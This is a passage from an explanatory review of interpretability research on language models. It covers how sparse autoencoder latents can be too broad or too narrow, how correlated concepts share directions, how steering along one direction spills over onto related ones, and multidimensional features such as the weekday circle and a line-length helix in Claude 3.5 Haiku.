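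Most concepts in a large model have no such rule. Templeton and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a latent's label fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Claude rated about 1,000 activations of each of four latents they had picked for their clear meanings. Strong activations scored high for all four latents, and weak ones scored lower. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. A latent for transport infrastructure was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly active on repair instructions about which through-hole to use for a part.

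Weak activations are also more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that on the median token where the Golden Gate latent is active, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's rubric. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a wider disappointment in 2024 and 2025, when latents that had seemed crisp proved much vaguer on closer inspection, but it gives no measurements.

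Templeton and colleagues argue in their defence that the largest activations affect behaviour most, which is compatible with the criticism. If a latent is active on ten tokens at strength 10 and on 90 tokens at strength 0.5, the median activation is only 0.5, but the ten strong ones supply 69 per cent of the total. The weak activations still need an explanation. The Arabic latent raised two possibilities, interference and a slightly wrong direction. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that strength might track how confident the model is, or how central an example is to the concept. If strength tracks centrality, the latent is like a coarse-coding zone with a soft edge, whereas the underlying feature could be perfectly crisp if the weak activations are interference. The rubric scores are consistent with both accounts.

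Sometimes a feature seems to respond to too many inputs because its label is too narrow. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typo in code" seemed a good label. Templeton and colleagues then tried other faulty programs and found the latent active on division by zero, invalid inputs, array overflows and attempts to add a string to a number. Forcing it to a high value made the model report an error in a correct program. A strongly negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. The broader label "errors in code" describes both when the latent is active and how it affects the model's output. The latent may not respond to every kind of error, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other latents represent particular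 kinds.

Other latents are narrower than they look. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 excerpts on which the latent was active, asked for ten similar texts and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Most latents in a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. But of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to be the reason, because human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for genuine excerpts.

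Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. These SAEs all describe the same layer of the same model, so at least some of the narrowness must come from the SAEs themselves. But before averaging, Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79 per cent of latents at the largest size.

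### Latents that are active on much of the text

Some latents are active on so many tokens that no topic could account for them. Many researchers regarded these dense latents as a defect of SAE training, and some changed the training loss to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested this view on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from every activation and trained a new SAE on what remained. If the training procedure were responsible, the new SAE should have developed dense latents too, but it developed very few. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE did develop dense latents. Training for longer also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

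The test shows that the dense signal is in the residual stream, but not that each dense latent is a feature of the model. Latents that are nearly always active together can span the right subspace while pointing in the wrong directions within it, because many sets of directions would rebuild the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

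Several groups of dense latents nevertheless have identifiable functions. About a fifth of those in layer 25 raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter. One of these is active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. About 40 per cent of the layer's dense latents have a substantial component in directions that barely influence which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident, so the pair apparently helps to regulate confidence. In earlier layers, some dense latents roughly separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". Looking only for a shared topic in the input text would not have revealed any of these functions.

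The features hardest to describe as single concepts are in the middle layers. Some dense latents there stay active through a long stretch of text about one topic, but the topic differs from document to document. For example, an opposing pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each side of such pairs and used a second language model to judge which side's examples the continuation resembled. For the layer 12 pair, the result was undecided in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same document and in 71 per cent when they came from other documents.

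One explanation is that the direction works like a register in a computer, holding whichever topic is current. Its meaning would then depend on the document, which contradicts the assumption that each direction has one meaning. The alternative is that the direction represents a general, abstract property that the judge could not recognise. Sun and colleagues think the specific, context-related steering effects support the register explanation, but they cannot rule out the alternative. More than half of the dense latents they studied remain unexplained.

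### Concepts that persist across tokens

A feature can also be broad because what it represents persists through a text. A story about a trial stays about a trial for hundreds of tokens, and if a model keeps track of this, consecutive activations will have something in common. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that up to about 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation lay in directions that the previous 100 or fewer activations already occupied. It also found that activations varied in more independent ways late in a text than early on, which is consistent with concepts accumulating. Some of the 80 per cent may reflect language, formatting and writing style rather than subject matter, since these persist too.

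Standard SAEs take no account of this continuity. Their training loss is a sum over tokens, with a separate sparsity penalty for each one. If z₁ to z_T are the lists of latent values at tokens 1 to T, and the penalty stands for the negative logarithm of a probability, then adding up the penalties amounts to assuming that

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

This assumes that the latents at one token are independent of the latents at the next, and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. The measurements contradict both assumptions.

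Under an assumption of this kind, a latent can still stay active across a whole document, as the dense latents show, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. A more serious problem arises when activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the number of latents the SAE can use per token. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with low reconstruction error must then switch between different sets of latents even for activations that are close together. One slowly changing quantity in the model could therefore look like a series of separate narrow features.

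Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, predicts part of each activation from the activations before it and applies a sparse code only to the rest. The predictable part divided stories into events and correctly parsed garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a wrong reading. Standard SAEs had significant trouble with both. This is good evidence that activations contain slow-moving structure that SAEs tend to break up. But the method makes its own assumption, that whatever earlier activations predict belongs together.

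Der, Kamath and Thompson tried a simpler method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In an average over 100 tokens, a property with strength 1 on every token keeps that strength, but one with strength 1 on a single token shrinks to 0.01.

This turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one were both trained on the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. In one conversation, the assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 (the right answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were less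 useful for picking out a turn from a set of ten, succeeding 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary latents.

The last comparison is somewhat uneven because the ordinary SAE supplies a new set of latents for every token, often including latents for specific words in the turn. It therefore isn't evidence against the idea that broad features can jointly specify something precisely. The wrong-answer example doesn't establish that the model has a "wrong answer" variable that later layers read, because an average can reveal a pattern that is not present in any single activation. Anthropic asks readers to treat the informal note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

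### Crisp features without names

A defender of the crisp picture could accept all these findings and still argue that a broad feature may have one exact meaning for which people lack a word. Researchers have found such meanings several times. The code-error latent looked like a typo detector until researchers tested it on division by zero. The latent for words beginning with R would have looked like noise to anyone who did not examine its effect on the next token. In the Othello network, "mine" and "yours" turned out to be better labels than "black" and "white". In each case, the better description was short and fit evidence beyond the examples that had first suggested a label.

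Without such a requirement, the reply could be used to defend any feature, because every collection of inputs matches the concept "belongs to this collection". The requirement matters for coarse coding, where each zone has an exact definition but the useful information is in which zones are active together. If some of a model's broad features work this way, researchers who study them one at a time could label each one accurately and still miss the quantity they jointly encode. Nobody has yet shown that language models use coarse coding in Hinton's sense, but methods that score latents individually would be unlikely to detect it.

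The reply is convincing for features such as sentence position and the next token's first letter, which mean the same thing in every document, but much less so for the latents whose topic changes from one document to another. A fixed abstract description of these latents, such as "the topic on this side is the current one", gives their role but not their content. Anyone monitoring the direction would still need the rest of the document to know what a high reading meant.

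Even if the reply succeeds, it supports only part of the claim that features are crisp. A feature for distance from the start of the sentence has one direction and one meaning, but every token has such a distance, so the condition "active only when the concept is present" excludes no tokens. The feature therefore lacks the sparsity that superposition relies on. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were often active took dimensions of their own. Language models may do something similar. Sun and colleagues found that the dense latents of layers 10 to 22 occupy largely the same subspace, which would be expected if the model reserved some dimensions for signals it always needs. The evidence would be stronger if narrow features were found to avoid that subspace.

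## Related concepts that share directions

In the basic theory of superposition, feature directions overlap only because the model has more features than dimensions, and it does not matter which features interfere with which. If the features were all independent and equally common, swapping the directions of any two, such as "December" and "carburettor", would leave the representation working just as well.

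When Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and later on Claude 3 Sonnet, latents with related meanings tended to point in similar directions. The basic theory doesn't explain this, because a model that only avoids interference should keep related concepts as far apart as unrelated ones. Even a perfect list of features, with the meaning of each and the inputs that activate it, wouldn't explain why they are arranged this way.

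*A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, found average cosines of only 0.0007 and 0.0014 among 1,000 randomly chosen latents at two layers of a model, so a direction common to all latents does not explain the clusters. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined a transformer with features for individual intersections, each of which allows a certain set of legal moves. These features had an average cosine of 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions. For 61 per cent of them, the nearest other feature belonged to an intersection with the same legal moves. Location had a weaker effect. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the closest fifth of pairs had an average cosine of 0.290 and the farthest fifth 0.213.

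Some of the overlap between latents may come from the SAE itself. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared latents for the opening letters of words, such as "ac" and "ak". Their median cosine similarity was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents but 0.008 in one of 131,072. A small dictionary may mix related features that a larger one separates.

### Constructive interference

Prieto and colleagues explain the clusters by dropping the assumption that features are independent. In a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, the rebuilt value of feature i is

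ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where f is a feature's true strength, w is its direction multiplied by a learned length, b is an offset, and the sum runs over all the other features j. The term |wᵢ|² fᵢ is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference. If features are independent, the interference is noise. If they tend to occur together, it is evidence about feature i, because the presence of related features makes feature i more likely to be present too.

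The smallest example has two features that share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When both are active at strength 1, the activation is 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2, and each reading is 1/√2 × √2 = 1, which is correct. Half of that reading is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other feature. The network makes no errors if the two always occur together. If only one is active, both read 0.5, and the activation is the same whichever one it is.

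Sharing a direction can still be better when such exceptions are uncommon. Suppose both features are active with probability q, only the first with probability r, and only the second with probability r. The shared direction produces two errors of 0.5 whenever one feature is active alone, so its average squared error is 2r × (0.25 + 0.25) = r. Opposite directions with a ReLU fail only when both features are active, so their average squared error is 2q. The shared direction has the lower error when r is below 2q, or equivalently when each feature is active in more than a third of the cases where the other is.

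The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If twelve features vary in only two independent ways, a network can rebuild all twelve from two dimensions. Prieto and colleagues show that the interference on each feature is then exactly (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's strength measured from its average. This interference supplies the part of the reading that the feature's own signal leaves out. Real text only approximates this case, so some interference will still raise the readings of absent features. A ReLU with a negative offset can remove much of that, so a network can benefit from some interference while filtering out the rest.

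*Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours sharing. To filter out all interference, a network must read each feature entirely from that feature's own signal, which requires every direction to have a length of about 1. The squared weights then add up to roughly the number of features, compared with only the number of dimensions in the ideal shared arrangement. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000.

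Having too few dimensions has a similar effect. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in earlier toy networks. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

### The bag-of-words experiment

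To test the idea on real text, Prieto and colleagues treated the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the true features, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each input was a list of zeros and ones showing which of these words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring word order and repetition. An autoencoder with a ReLU compressed this list and then rebuilt it.

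With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. Two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data can exaggerate clusters, but these clusters appeared in maps made with three different methods.

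The months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs in the same passages as February and December more often than with August, and these correlations already contained the circle before any training. A network with 1,000 dimensions reproduced it. A purely linear decoder could recover the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), although no two of their directions were at right angles. The network therefore did not need its ReLU to separate them.

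The network's reconstruction of a word can depend heavily on context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages its R² was above 0.5, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages containing it. Results were similar for the surnames of the band's members. When "Christmas" appeared alone, it reached only about 0.2 of its correct value, and in passages the rest came from words such as "December". If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false positive.

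This mechanism adds to the older account of superposition without replacing it. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder. Not all of the 522 are evidence of helpful interference, because a word whose direction is almost perpendicular to the others is also easy to recover linearly.

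Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still fell into sensible clusters. A rare chemical term can cluster with other chemical terms because the network stores the passage's general subject but not whether that term occurred. A concept's direction being close to those of related concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept accurately.

These networks differ greatly from language models. The autoencoder has to store all the words of a passage at once, whereas the residual stream at one token has to hold whatever helps to predict later text. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is nearly the autoencoder's task. The experiment shows that correlations in ordinary text are strong enough to produce this geometry, but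 not that they cause it in a model trained to predict the next token.

### How text statistics produce the circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the cause. It starts from the observation that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of how much more often each pair of months occurs together than chance would predict, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place.

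The strongest patterns in such a table are waves. The slowest wave rises and falls once a year and comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine, which together give each month a position on a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues proved that word-embedding methods such as word2vec place the months on a circle, because these methods learn the strongest patterns in such tables. The predicted shapes also closely matched the internal representations of large language models, which the proof does not cover. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one among major and minor chords that produces the circle of fifths.

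Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the table. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order ("May" was left out of this analysis). The missing information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which occurs more often with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

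This result changes the explanation based on correlated features. Two concepts can share directions even if no text mentions both, as long as they appear with similar words. The geometry is also hard to remove by editing the training data, because the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary.

A circle can also form when the data contain no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and showed it each pair of numbers only once. The network stored sines and cosines because they are useful for the calculation. It was still 94 per cent accurate when the researchers kept only the directions storing these values, and accuracy fell to 3 per cent when they removed those directions. The researchers therefore suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how features occur together before attributing it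 to shared directions.

### Scales of meaning in Llama and Qwen

Months are a special case because they have an obvious order and a clear statistical pattern. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked for shared directions among much more general concepts. They drew on psychology research, begun in the 1950s, in which people rate words on scales such as soft–hard or good–bad. Ratings on dozens of scales usually reduce to about three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

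Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States. On average, 24 people rated each of the 360 words on each of the 32 scales. To get a vector for a word, Kozlowski and Boutyline gave the model four prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. For each scale, they built a *semantic axis* by taking the difference between the vectors in each of ten antonym pairs, such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible", and averaging the differences.

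The words' positions along these axes matched the human ratings fairly well, with correlations from just over 0.3 for the weakest scale to more than 0.8 for the strongest. Axes also overlapped more when the human ratings on their scales were related. For example, if people tended to rate the same words as both soft and kind, the soft–hard and kind–cruel axes had a higher cosine similarity.

Three components accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance among the 32 axes in the 3B model and more than 33 per cent in the 70B model. If the axes were all at right angles, three components would account for about 9 per cent (3/32). The space spanned by the three components was similar to the one from the survey, although only the first component, evaluation, matched closely on its own. Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B gave similar results.

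These figures are hard to reconcile with a model that keeps "kind" and "soft" as far apart as possible, but they are compatible with a different kind of crisp feature. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for goodness, for what is specific to kindness and for what is specific to beauty. "Kind" differs from "cruel" in both goodness and kindness, and "beautiful" differs from "ugly" in both goodness and beauty. If goodness contributes 0.5 to each axis of length 1, the two axes have a cosine of 0.25, even though the model's features don't overlap. The human concepts would then share directions because they have a component in common. The direction for "kind" would be a combination of features, so a researcher would still be wrong to treat it as a single feature.

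### Whether the method creates the overlap

The axes may also overlap simply because their word lists do. If the lists for kind–cruel and soft–hard both included "gentle" minus "harsh", the two axes would share a component however the model represented the concepts. With ten pairs per axis, and with the difference vectors of distinct pairs equally long and at right angles, each shared pair would add 0.1 to the cosine. People are also more likely to choose the same words for related scales, so shared words could produce the match with the survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, but they report no test for shared words.

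Subtracting antonym vectors does not create much overlap by itself. *SemAxis* (2018) defined 732 axes in word2vec embeddings, each starting from one pair of antonyms. The average absolute cosine between axes was 0.062, compared with about 0.046 for random directions in those 300-dimensional embeddings, so most of the axes were close to perpendicular. However, these axes covered a much wider range of subjects than the 32 survey scales, and *SemAxis* had filtered out very similar pairs.

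An earlier paper, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), applied the same method to the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models, using 28 scales. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosines correlated at 0.76 with the relations between scales in the survey. *Whitening* the embeddings, which removes the correlations between directions and gives them all equal variance, reduced the match between the words' positions and the human ratings by about 20 per cent.

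The match with people's judgements dropped when whitening removed the overlap between directions, which suggests that those judgements rely on the variance the directions share. But whitening also magnifies directions along which embeddings hardly vary, and extra noise from these could explain part of the drop.

Words shared between lists may well inflate the cosines, but they probably do not explain the whole pattern, since related features also overlap in the bag-of-words networks, which use no word lists. An easy direct test would be to rebuild the axes from lists with no words in common and measure how far the cosines fall.

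Other choices of method can change the cosines far more. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built directions for four values, including accuracy and social justice, from 1,255 questions about climate change. When they subtracted activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt that emphasised the value, the cosines between the four directions were 0.70 to 0.85. Linear probes trained on the same questions and model gave cosines below 0.20.

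A likely reason is that all the subtractions used a neutral prompt as the baseline. Whatever distinguishes an opinionated persona from a neutral one would therefore be part of all four directions. If this shared part made up three quarters of each direction's squared length, it would produce cosines of 0.75 even if the values had nothing else in common. Antonym pairs avoid this problem because both words in a pair receive the same prompts.

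### Spillover from steering

If directions overlap, steering along one also changes the reading along the others. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models whether they associated a word such as "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard". While the models computed their answers, the researchers added a vector along another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations at the tokens of "piano". The added vector was a third as long as the activation. If the cosine between the two axes is 0.3, this raises the reading along soft–hard by about a tenth of the activation's length.

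The experiment showed that steering a word along one axis also changed the model's answers on related axes. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft. Over all pairs of axes, the size and direction of this *spillover* tracked the cosine between them. The researchers changed only the tokens of the rated word, not the final token from which the model produced its answer, so the effect had to pass through the later layers. Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general. The earlier study of Gemma's embeddings found the same relation, with average spillover of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model.

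A researcher who knows the cosines can try to cancel the spillover. In the earlier example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.6. Adding 1.5625 units of cat and subtracting 0.9375 units of happy changes the cat reading by 1.5625 − 0.9375 × 0.6 = 1 and the happy reading by 1.5625 × 0.6 − 0.9375 = 0. The general form of this correction uses the inverse of the table of dot products. Pan and colleagues applied it to their four values in Llama 3.2 3B. Language models then judged whether a steered answer emphasised each value more than an unsteered one did.

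| Method | Target value emphasised more | Other values emphasised more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-prompt directions, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Neutral-prompt directions, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Probe directions, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |

A rate of 50 per cent means no change in emphasis. By that measure, steering had on average hardly any effect on the other values before the correction, despite the high cosines. Most of the improvement, which Pan and colleagues present as the removal of spillover, came from pushing those values below their normal level. The nearly perpendicular probe directions also did no better than the strongly overlapping ones. Cosines predicted spillover well among the semantic axes, but here they were a poor predictor of what the model wrote.

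### Overlaps that recur in other models

Overlaps that come only from packing should differ between separately trained models, as the interference weights did in Olah and colleagues' toy networks. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for overlaps that recur across two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They searched SAE dictionaries for pairs of latents with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions, and kept the pairs with close counterparts in both models.

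Some of these patterns carried over to larger Llama and Gemma models. The effect was fairly clear for concepts such as locations, but hard to distinguish from chance for several other kinds of concept. Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is "NOT random".

Most of the overlaps do not match any relation that a person would recognise. Two language models assessed 459,229 of the pairs, and at least one labelled the concepts as plausibly linked in only 27.7 per cent. In a separate test, a model compared 3,800 overlapping pairs with pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. It picked the pair with more overlap as more closely related 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Gong and colleagues give the example of Beethoven and frustration, which might be linked through accounts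 of his deafness.

The number of shared pairs is not very informative, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains more than 500 million pairs and some will match by coincidence. The descriptions are also weak evidence, because a language model wrote them and a latent that is broader than its label may be related to another latent in a way that neither label mentions. The transfer to larger models is harder to dismiss. Since these models all learned from large amounts of human text, they may have picked up the same faint associations, much as seasonal words preserve the order of the months even when the months never occur together. The overlaps would then be statistically meaningful, even if nobody could name the meaning, and less of the overlap would be due to random packing.

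### Overlap and co-activation

Two features interfere only if they are active at the same time, and a cosine says nothing about that. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the *effective interference* between two latents as

I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the cosine of their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Suppose M is 4. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on one token in a thousand have an effective interference of 0.002. Two with a cosine of only 0.1 that are active together on one token in five have 0.08, which is 40 times as much.

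Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents. In the most constrained versions, which used the same directions to detect latents and to rebuild activations, the total overlap between directions rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training separated the latents that were often active together and allowed the others to overlap. In versions with separate directions for detecting and rebuilding, latents that were often active together tended to have positive cosines with each other. In these versions, the interactions between latents amounted to 40–50 per cent of the reconstruction's average squared length before positive and negative interactions cancelled, and 15–25 per cent afterwards.

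The overlaps that an SAE finds depend partly on its design. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' directions can vary independently of the similarity of their activation patterns, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. A high cosine between two latents therefore doesn't imply that they occur together, or vice versa, so attributing an overlap to co-occurrence requires measuring both similarities.

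Costa and Tolooshams also call positive interference "constructive", but they mean only that two components point partly the same way, so they add up to a longer vector. This may or may not make the reconstruction more accurate. Prieto and colleagues could check accuracy by comparing each rebuilt word with the true one.

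## Concepts that need several dimensions

The third sense of "large" is the claim that some features fill two or more dimensions and do not divide into one-dimensional parts. This is a stronger claim than overlap, because seven weekday directions that overlap in calendar order could still be seven separate features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) gave this claim a testable definition and searched language models for features that fit it.

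### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input in some set. A feature for place names might assign each place its latitude and longitude. Like a position on a chessboard, this splits into two separate features, so the definition has to exclude such cases. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that satisfy either of these conditions:

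- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b) and knowing one gives no information about the other. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The parts are never active together. An example is a feature for dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed.

If no choice of axes satisfies either condition, the feature is *irreducible*.

Real activations satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come to each. Their *separability index* is the mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, at the rotation where it is lowest. Their *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

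The weekdays in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 47.5 per cent. Seven equally common, noise-free points spaced evenly around a circle would have a separability index of 1.95 bits and a mixture index of 29 per cent, because a line can pass through two of the seven. The weekdays presumably differ from this ideal because real activations scatter around their ideal positions and vary in strength. They still ranked ninth among 1,000 groups of SAE latents with similar directions. The years of the twentieth century ranked 15th and the months 28th.

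Engels and colleagues found few other examples they could interpret. They do not know whether such features are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them. The definition is purely statistical, so a feature can satisfy it without affecting anything the model does.

### The weekday circle

We can number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day j at the point (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)). Monday is then at (1, 0), and each later day is another 51.4 degrees around the circle.

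Moving forward k days means rotating by 360k/7 degrees. With Monday as day 0, four days after Friday is day 4 + 4 = 8, at 411.4 degrees. That is the same angle as 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. If the days lay on a straight line, the model would need a separate rule for getting from Sunday back to Monday.

If the day is at angle α and the rotation is β, the new point is

(cos α cos β − sin α sin β, sin α cos β + cos α sin β).

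For a fixed number of days, this is a fixed linear transformation. When the text supplies both the day and the number of days, the model has to multiply their coordinates, which requires a non-linear component such as a multilayer perceptron.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it.

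For Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a probe to find the plane in which activations for the different days form a circle. They then moved an activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane they had found earlier by grouping SAE latents, without using any questions about dates, worked nearly as well.

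They also placed Mistral's activation at points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle and much less on the distance from the centre, so later layers get the day from its position in the plane. But these experiments changed only the starting day, so they do not establish that the model finds the answer by rotating that day's position around the circle.

### Addition without rotation

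*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the token for the starting month or day, the researchers found the months or days arranged in a circle throughout the model. At the final token, where the model combines the two inputs, information about the answer appeared by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

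In between, the model does ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated months question, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made the model answer an addition prompt with the sum from the months question. If the month was March, the sum could be 3 or 15, and the model answered the addition prompt with different numbers in the two cases, so the copied activation held a sum that had not yet been converted to a month.

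Feucht and colleagues traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. For instance, 4 and 14 share a point on the circle with period 10, but circles with longer periods distinguish them.

This model therefore uses the weekday circle as an input to the calculation but does the calculation elsewhere. There is still evidence that language models use multidimensional features, since the model represents the sum itself on several circles. However, the shape of a concept is not enough to infer how a model reasons about it.

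### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

Many documents in training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines broken at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. If a 50-character line already has 42 characters, a space and an eight-letter word will not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, using prose they had wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

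When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variance, and in the first three the curve resembled a helix. A linear probe recovered the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985. A probe can succeed on such a curve as well as on a straight line, because a helix rises steadily along its axis, like a spiral staircase.

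The twists make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. A straight line inside a circle of radius 1 can be at most 2 units long, but the circumference is 6.28 units, so neighbouring points can be about three times as far apart around the circle as along the line. Using 150 perpendicular directions would separate the counts completely but take up far more of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise between separating the counts and saving space.

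Removing the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, replacing the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for other character counts changed whether the model broke the line.

The later steps use the whole curve. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to align with the other at a fixed offset, so that their dot product is large when the number of characters left in the line falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. The model places this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

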